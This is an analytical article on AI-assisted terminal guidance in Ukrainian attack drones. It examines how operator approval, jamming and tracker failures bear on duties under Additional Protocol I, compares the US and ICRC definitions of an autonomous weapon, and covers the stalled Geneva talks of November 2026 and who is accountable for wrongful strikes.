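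Most of that gain doesn't require software to choose the target. Terminal guidance frees the pilot for only the last 20 seconds of an 800-second, 20-kilometre flight. If the drone also navigated by itself and the operator needed only 30 seconds to approve its target, one person could handle 26 drones in the time it now takes to fly one. Crews would still have to prepare and launch them. Removing the approval as well would save only another 30 seconds per drone, compared with the 13 minutes already saved.

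The case for removing the operator's decision rests more on speed and jamming. If five drones find trucks at the same moment and one operator handles them in turn, the fifth drone waits two minutes, and by then its truck has driven 1.2 kilometres. Tsvok told Reuters that AI systems could eventually decide faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. A second operator would shorten the wait, but Ukraine is short of personnel.

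Jamming is the harder problem because an operator who loses the video feed can't see the target to approve it. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, said in 2025 that his organisation was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. Under those conditions, a rule requiring the operator's approval once the drone reaches the target would stop many drones from attacking. A commander who is losing soldiers will find that hard to accept, particularly if Russia doesn't follow such a rule.

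Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be fully or partly removed from controlling the drones and from decisions about engaging targets. The forecast is easy to fulfil because partial removal would be enough. Walrus thought both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and he expected adoption to grow within 18 months. A colleague with the call sign Jack was more doubtful, because systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision are still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale.

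Soldiers have a practical reason for caution near the front, where AI targeting may mistake one of their own vehicles for an enemy's. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, said in 2025 that crews generally avoided using it there. She thought it worked best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars, air defences and jamming stations. Few friendly troops are at that distance, and an operator's decision to attack a fixed radar is less likely to be outdated when the drone strikes than a decision to attack a truck on a public road.

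## The laws of war and responsibility for a strike

A strike with terminal guidance has to follow the same rules as an attack with a rifle or an artillery shell. The most important ones are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, which both Ukraine and Russia have ratified. No treaty deals specifically with drones that steer themselves, and no rule sets a minimum time between a pilot's decision and the impact.

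### Four duties

- Articles 48 and 52 require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only the military ones.
- Article 51 forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, including checking the target and choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians.
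- Article 57 also requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once they can see that its target is not a military one or that it would harm civilians excessively.

An object counts as military only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a buhanka van borrowed to carry troops qualifies only while the army is using it. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian. Soldiers are no longer lawful targets once they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless.

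The rule on excessive harm has no formula, and it depends on what the attacker could expect, not on what happened. If a cyclist nobody could have foreseen rides up to a fuel tanker just before impact, the pilot has not broken the rule. A pilot who flies a drone into the same tanker in a crowded market may have broken it even if the charge fails to explode.

All four duties fall on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that software can carry out technical tasks, but commanders and soldiers have to judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. Some military lawyers think Article 57 only requires an analysis, which software might one day do as well as a person. That dispute hardly affects a drone whose pilot has already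 done the analysis.

### The argument from older missiles

The usual legal defence of terminal guidance is that a person identifies a lawful target, the drone reliably hits it, and armies already accept fire-and-forget missiles that work the same way. The gunner of an American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks its infrared seeker onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover. The missile follows the vehicle's image by itself, and the gunner can't call it back.

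If the premises are true, a pilot who locks a drone onto a Russian army truck does nothing legally new. Like a Javelin gunner, he still has to consider any civilians nearby.

### Identifying a target on a cheap camera

At 500 metres, a truck is about five pixels wide on the example camera from earlier, so a pilot often can't identify a target from his own video. The Protocol requires him to do everything feasible to verify the target, but he doesn't have to do it from that video alone. The ICRC says that decisions should rest on information from all sources reasonably available. The pilot can lawfully lock onto a truck he can't identify on his screen if a reconnaissance crew has watched soldiers load shells into it and has followed it ever since. If he knows only that something is on a road that civilians also use, he is guessing that it is a military target.

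The pilot also has to lock onto the same vehicle the other crew identified. At two kilometres, two vehicles ten metres apart are about two pixels apart in his picture. If a bus is following an army truck, he could easily put the cursor on the bus.

The quality of the identification depends mostly on the crew's other information. The identification is reliable for a vehicle that someone has watched closely, and much less so for one that software has just highlighted. An operator who approves a prompt reading "truck" without looking further has not verified the target.

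### Hitting the object the pilot chose

Every weapon misses sometimes, and a miss alone doesn't violate the laws of war. Article 51 forbids weapons that an attacker can't direct at a specific military target. The ICRC interprets the law as also requiring that a weapon can be used lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. A drone that can follow a truck across open fields easily meets the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet if the army also expects to use the drone among houses and parked cars.

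What the drone hits after losing the truck matters more than how often it loses the truck. The hypothetical tracker with a one percent chance of losing the truck each second loses it in 18 percent of 20-second approaches. Suppose the drone then hits a civilian vehicle or a house one time in 50 in open country, and one time in two in a town. It would hit something civilian in about 0.4 percent of all attacks in open country and nine percent in the town. A commander could reasonably allow the drone in open country and ban it in the town.

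Advertised hit rates don't help him decide, because they don't record what the drones hit when they missed.

According to the ICRC, the user of an ordinary guided weapon has to understand how the guidance works, and how smoke or false satellite signals might affect it, to judge whether an attack is lawful. A drone crew would likewise need to know what confuses its tracker, such as trees and shiny puddles. Pilots usually spend a day or less on the automatic functions, which is enough to learn how to lock onto a target but probably not to learn all the ways the lock can fail.

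Article 36 makes the state responsible for determining, before it adopts a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says that a change to how a weapon functions requires a new review. NORDA's first Underdog software locked onto targets from 400 metres, and a later version allows approaches from 2,000 metres. A review of the first version would not establish how the tracker behaves over the longer distance. Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that military institutions set their rules for hardware and never planned for a software update that expands a weapon's capabilities a week later.

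### How far the missile comparison goes

The most important similarity between a Javelin missile and a drone with terminal guidance is that a person picks one object and a computer follows its image. The drone gives its pilot more control, because he can call off the attack for as long as his link works. Losing control after the target lock can't by itself make a weapon unlawful, because the Javelin would then be unlawful too.

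Each drone model needs its own evidence that it is good enough, separate from the evidence for missiles like the Javelin. Armies test expensive missiles at length before they buy them, and the Javelin's main targets are tanks, which few people would mistake for anything civilian. A $70 module on a $400 drone has had much less testing, and its users often send it after trucks and vans.

The comparison with a Javelin does not hold when a drone finds its own target, because a Javelin gunner has already found the target when he fires. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and similar weapons had hunted down retreating forces in Libya in 2020. According to a passage of the report quoted by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, the operators had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link, which the experts called "fire, forget and find".

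### When the pilot can no longer abort

The duty to cancel a strike begins when it becomes apparent that something is wrong. A pilot whose screen has gone blank can't see that a family has walked up to the target truck. If jamming blocks only his commands, he may see the family but be unable to cancel the strike. He doesn't breach the duty in either case, because the law requires only what is practically possible.

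But the pilot could often have foreseen the problem before locking onto the target, when he still had a choice. The ICRC argues that the rules may require a crew to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, instead of an autonomous one, if this is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians. Its paper does not analyse drones that a pilot has locked onto a target, but the duty to choose weapons carefully applies to every weapon, so the same reasoning should hold for these drones.

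A crew might find a military truck parked 15 kilometres away, beside a farmhouse whose family is out but may come back. A fibre-optic drone can reach the truck and lets the pilot turn it away until the last moment, so a crew with one ready should probably use it. If the crew has only a radio drone, it can wait for the truck to leave, or lock on from 300 metres instead of 1,000 to shorten the time without control. If the truck carries rockets that are about to fire on a town, waiting also puts lives at risk, and an immediate attack with terminal guidance may be lawful.

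A unit with no fibre-optic drones to spare has fewer feasible choices, so an attack that is lawful for it can be unlawful for a better-equipped unit.

### The drone that falls out of control

The alternative to terminal guidance is often an ordinary radio-controlled drone, which also endangers bystanders. If it loses its link, it comes down with its explosive charge in a place nobody chose. A more accurate drone may therefore harm fewer people.

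Jajcay's records give some idea of the possible gain. His team lost 31 drones to Russian jamming for every 43 hits. If terminal guidance had saved half of them, and the saved drones had hit as often as his other unjammed drones, the team would have needed about 82 launches for 43 hits and lost about 13 drones to jamming instead of 31.

Bystanders would probably gain less than this suggests. Jammers tend to be beside military equipment, so many of the drones they stop come down in fields and trenches with no civilians around. An army may also use its better drones to attack more often, and in places where it would not have risked an attack before. And if the pilot chooses the wrong vehicle, such as a bus, a more accurate drone is more likely to hit it.

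The argument still has legal force, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm. That could mean preferring a guided drone to an ordinary one near a village where jamming is strong. Neither army publishes figures on harm to bystanders for each type of guidance, so there is no way to measure the overall effect.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It classes terminal guidance towards a selected target as semi-autonomous, along with fire-and-forget missiles.

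The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on who selects the target. Such a weapon applies force when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. Under this definition, "locking on" to a target defined beforehand doesn't make a weapon autonomous. According to the ICRC (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon therefore can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

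| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot has locked onto a truck | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that highlights targets and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks by itself | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| The same drone with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous, under supervision | Autonomous |
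| Anti-vehicle mine that a passing vehicle sets off | Outside the directive | Autonomous, in a rudimentary form |

The two definitions classify both kinds of drone the same way. The Hornet is semi-autonomous if Azov's account of its operators is right, but autonomous whenever it works as Barros describes.

The US directive and the Red Cross definition may classify a drone differently when its operator targets a group. Suppose an operator sees a convoy of ten trucks and sends a drone to hit any one of them. Under the US directive, he has arguably selected a specific group, so the drone is semi-autonomous. Under the Red Cross definition, the drone looks autonomous if it then picks a truck by matching it to a profile, though the operator knows much more about what it will hit than if he had sent it to search a road.

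Tracking software that loses one truck and picks up another is also hard to classify, because it has in effect used a target profile. The US definition depends on what the designers intended, so the drone would still count as semi-autonomous. But the original 2012 US directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting new targets after losing its communications link, and a poorly designed function for reacquiring lost targets could do that.

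Neither definition determines what is lawful. The US directive, which binds only American forces, allows autonomous weapons if they pass extra reviews and let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Mako notes in Small Wars Journal that the meaning of "appropriate" is still unclear, particularly under jamming.

### What the law asks of a drone that searches

The ICRC regards each strike by a weapon that chooses its own target as an attack that starts at activation. A crew that sends out such a drone therefore has to satisfy itself, before the search begins, that every strike the drone might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search.

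This is feasible for a small area of sea where the only possible targets are warships, but much harder on a Ukrainian road. In one of the paper's examples, soldiers use ordinary utility trucks, and a weapon that looks for those trucks may strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. In another, a crew activates a weapon to find troop carriers even though it could expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike. The ICRC calls that an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful, regardless of what the weapon hits.

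By this standard, Kokhanovskyy's test near Bakhmut, in which the drones were to attack everything they found, was lawful only if the crew had good grounds to believe that no civilians remained there. He has given no details of any check for civilians.

Searching for people is harder still. No single gesture counts everywhere as surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk. A man laying down his rifle also moves much like one about to aim it. Uniforms may not help either. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) quotes a Ukrainian drone pilot, call sign Lexus, who asked what Ukraine would do if Russian soldiers began dressing as civilians. Soldiers in civilian clothes remain lawful targets, but software trained to attack them would also attack civilians.

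The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects the user can't adequately understand and predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places without civilians, and would limit how long and how widely they can search. These rules would not apply to a drone that a pilot locks onto a truck. A Hornet that selected trucks by itself on a public road would probably break several of them. The ban could also apply to it, because the ICRC expects weapons that use machine learning to be unpredictable.

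Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College told Kirichenko that Ukraine should slow down and train its models to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Otherwise, he said, it could lose international legitimacy and with it American support.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for binding rules.

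The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The text got weaker through the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, though Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" that might not be binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone from the text.

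Russia had also blocked the conference's agenda on the opening day. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat had already acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control and said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty, but diplomats told The Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, were looking for a consensus.

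Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report, lists Ukraine among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. "Willingness" may not indicate firm support, since the summary also counts European and NATO states in general as willing but says Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement.

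Ukraine's other diplomatic choices are consistent with this. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* reports that Ukraine signed a joint declaration on military AI in February 2026. Russia refused to sign. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI in late 2025 by 166 votes to five, with Russia and the United States opposed. None of these texts restricts what a Ukrainian drone crew may do.

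Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) demanded in the heading of her statement that no weapon put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

Løvold expects states that want a treaty to negotiate it outside the convention. Most countries did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after deciding that the convention's mine rules were too weak. Such a treaty would not need Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia either. Ukraine would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused.

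### Who answers for a wrong strike

Mako asks in Small Wars Journal who would be accountable if a drone chose its own target: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. With terminal guidance the answer is usually clearer, because a particular pilot chose the target.

The state has the broadest responsibility. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. This responsibility does not depend on proving which soldier was at fault.

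A pilot's responsibility for a strike depends on what he knew and could have done. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, it is a war crime to attack civilians deliberately, or to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will harm civilians excessively. An honest mistake after a proper check is not a war crime. A careless mistake may break the duty of precaution without being a crime under the Protocol, but an army can punish it under its own disciplinary rules.

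Commanders must prevent violations by their subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 make a commander responsible if he knew, or should have known from the information he had, that they were about to commit a violation and he did not do what he could to stop it.

| Wrong strike | Who is most likely to answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot locks onto a bus that he hasn't tried to identify | Pilot and state | He skipped a check that he could have made |
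| A commander keeps ordering long-distance locks in a town after reports that the tracker drifts | Commander and state | He knew of the danger and could have reduced it |
| A tracker fails because the army never reviewed new software | State | It neglected its duty to review weapons |
| A crew sends a searching drone to a road with civilian traffic | Crew, commander and state | They launched an indiscriminate attack |
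| A well-tested tracker fails in a way nobody could have foreseen | Possibly nobody | Nobody broke a duty |

In the fourth case, people can still be held responsible even though the drone has no pilot. Someone chose the road and launched the drone, just as people sent the Molniya to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It can be harder to prove what they knew about the software.

The manufacturer faces the least legal risk under the laws of war, which mainly bind states and the people who fight. Its liability depends on national law and its contract with the army. An engineer who knowingly helped to plan an attack on civilians could face criminal charges like anyone else, but an unintended software error is not a war crime. The case against a company would be strongest if it knew that its tracker jumped to other vehicles and hid this from the army. The pilot and his commander could then truthfully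 say that they could not have foreseen the error.
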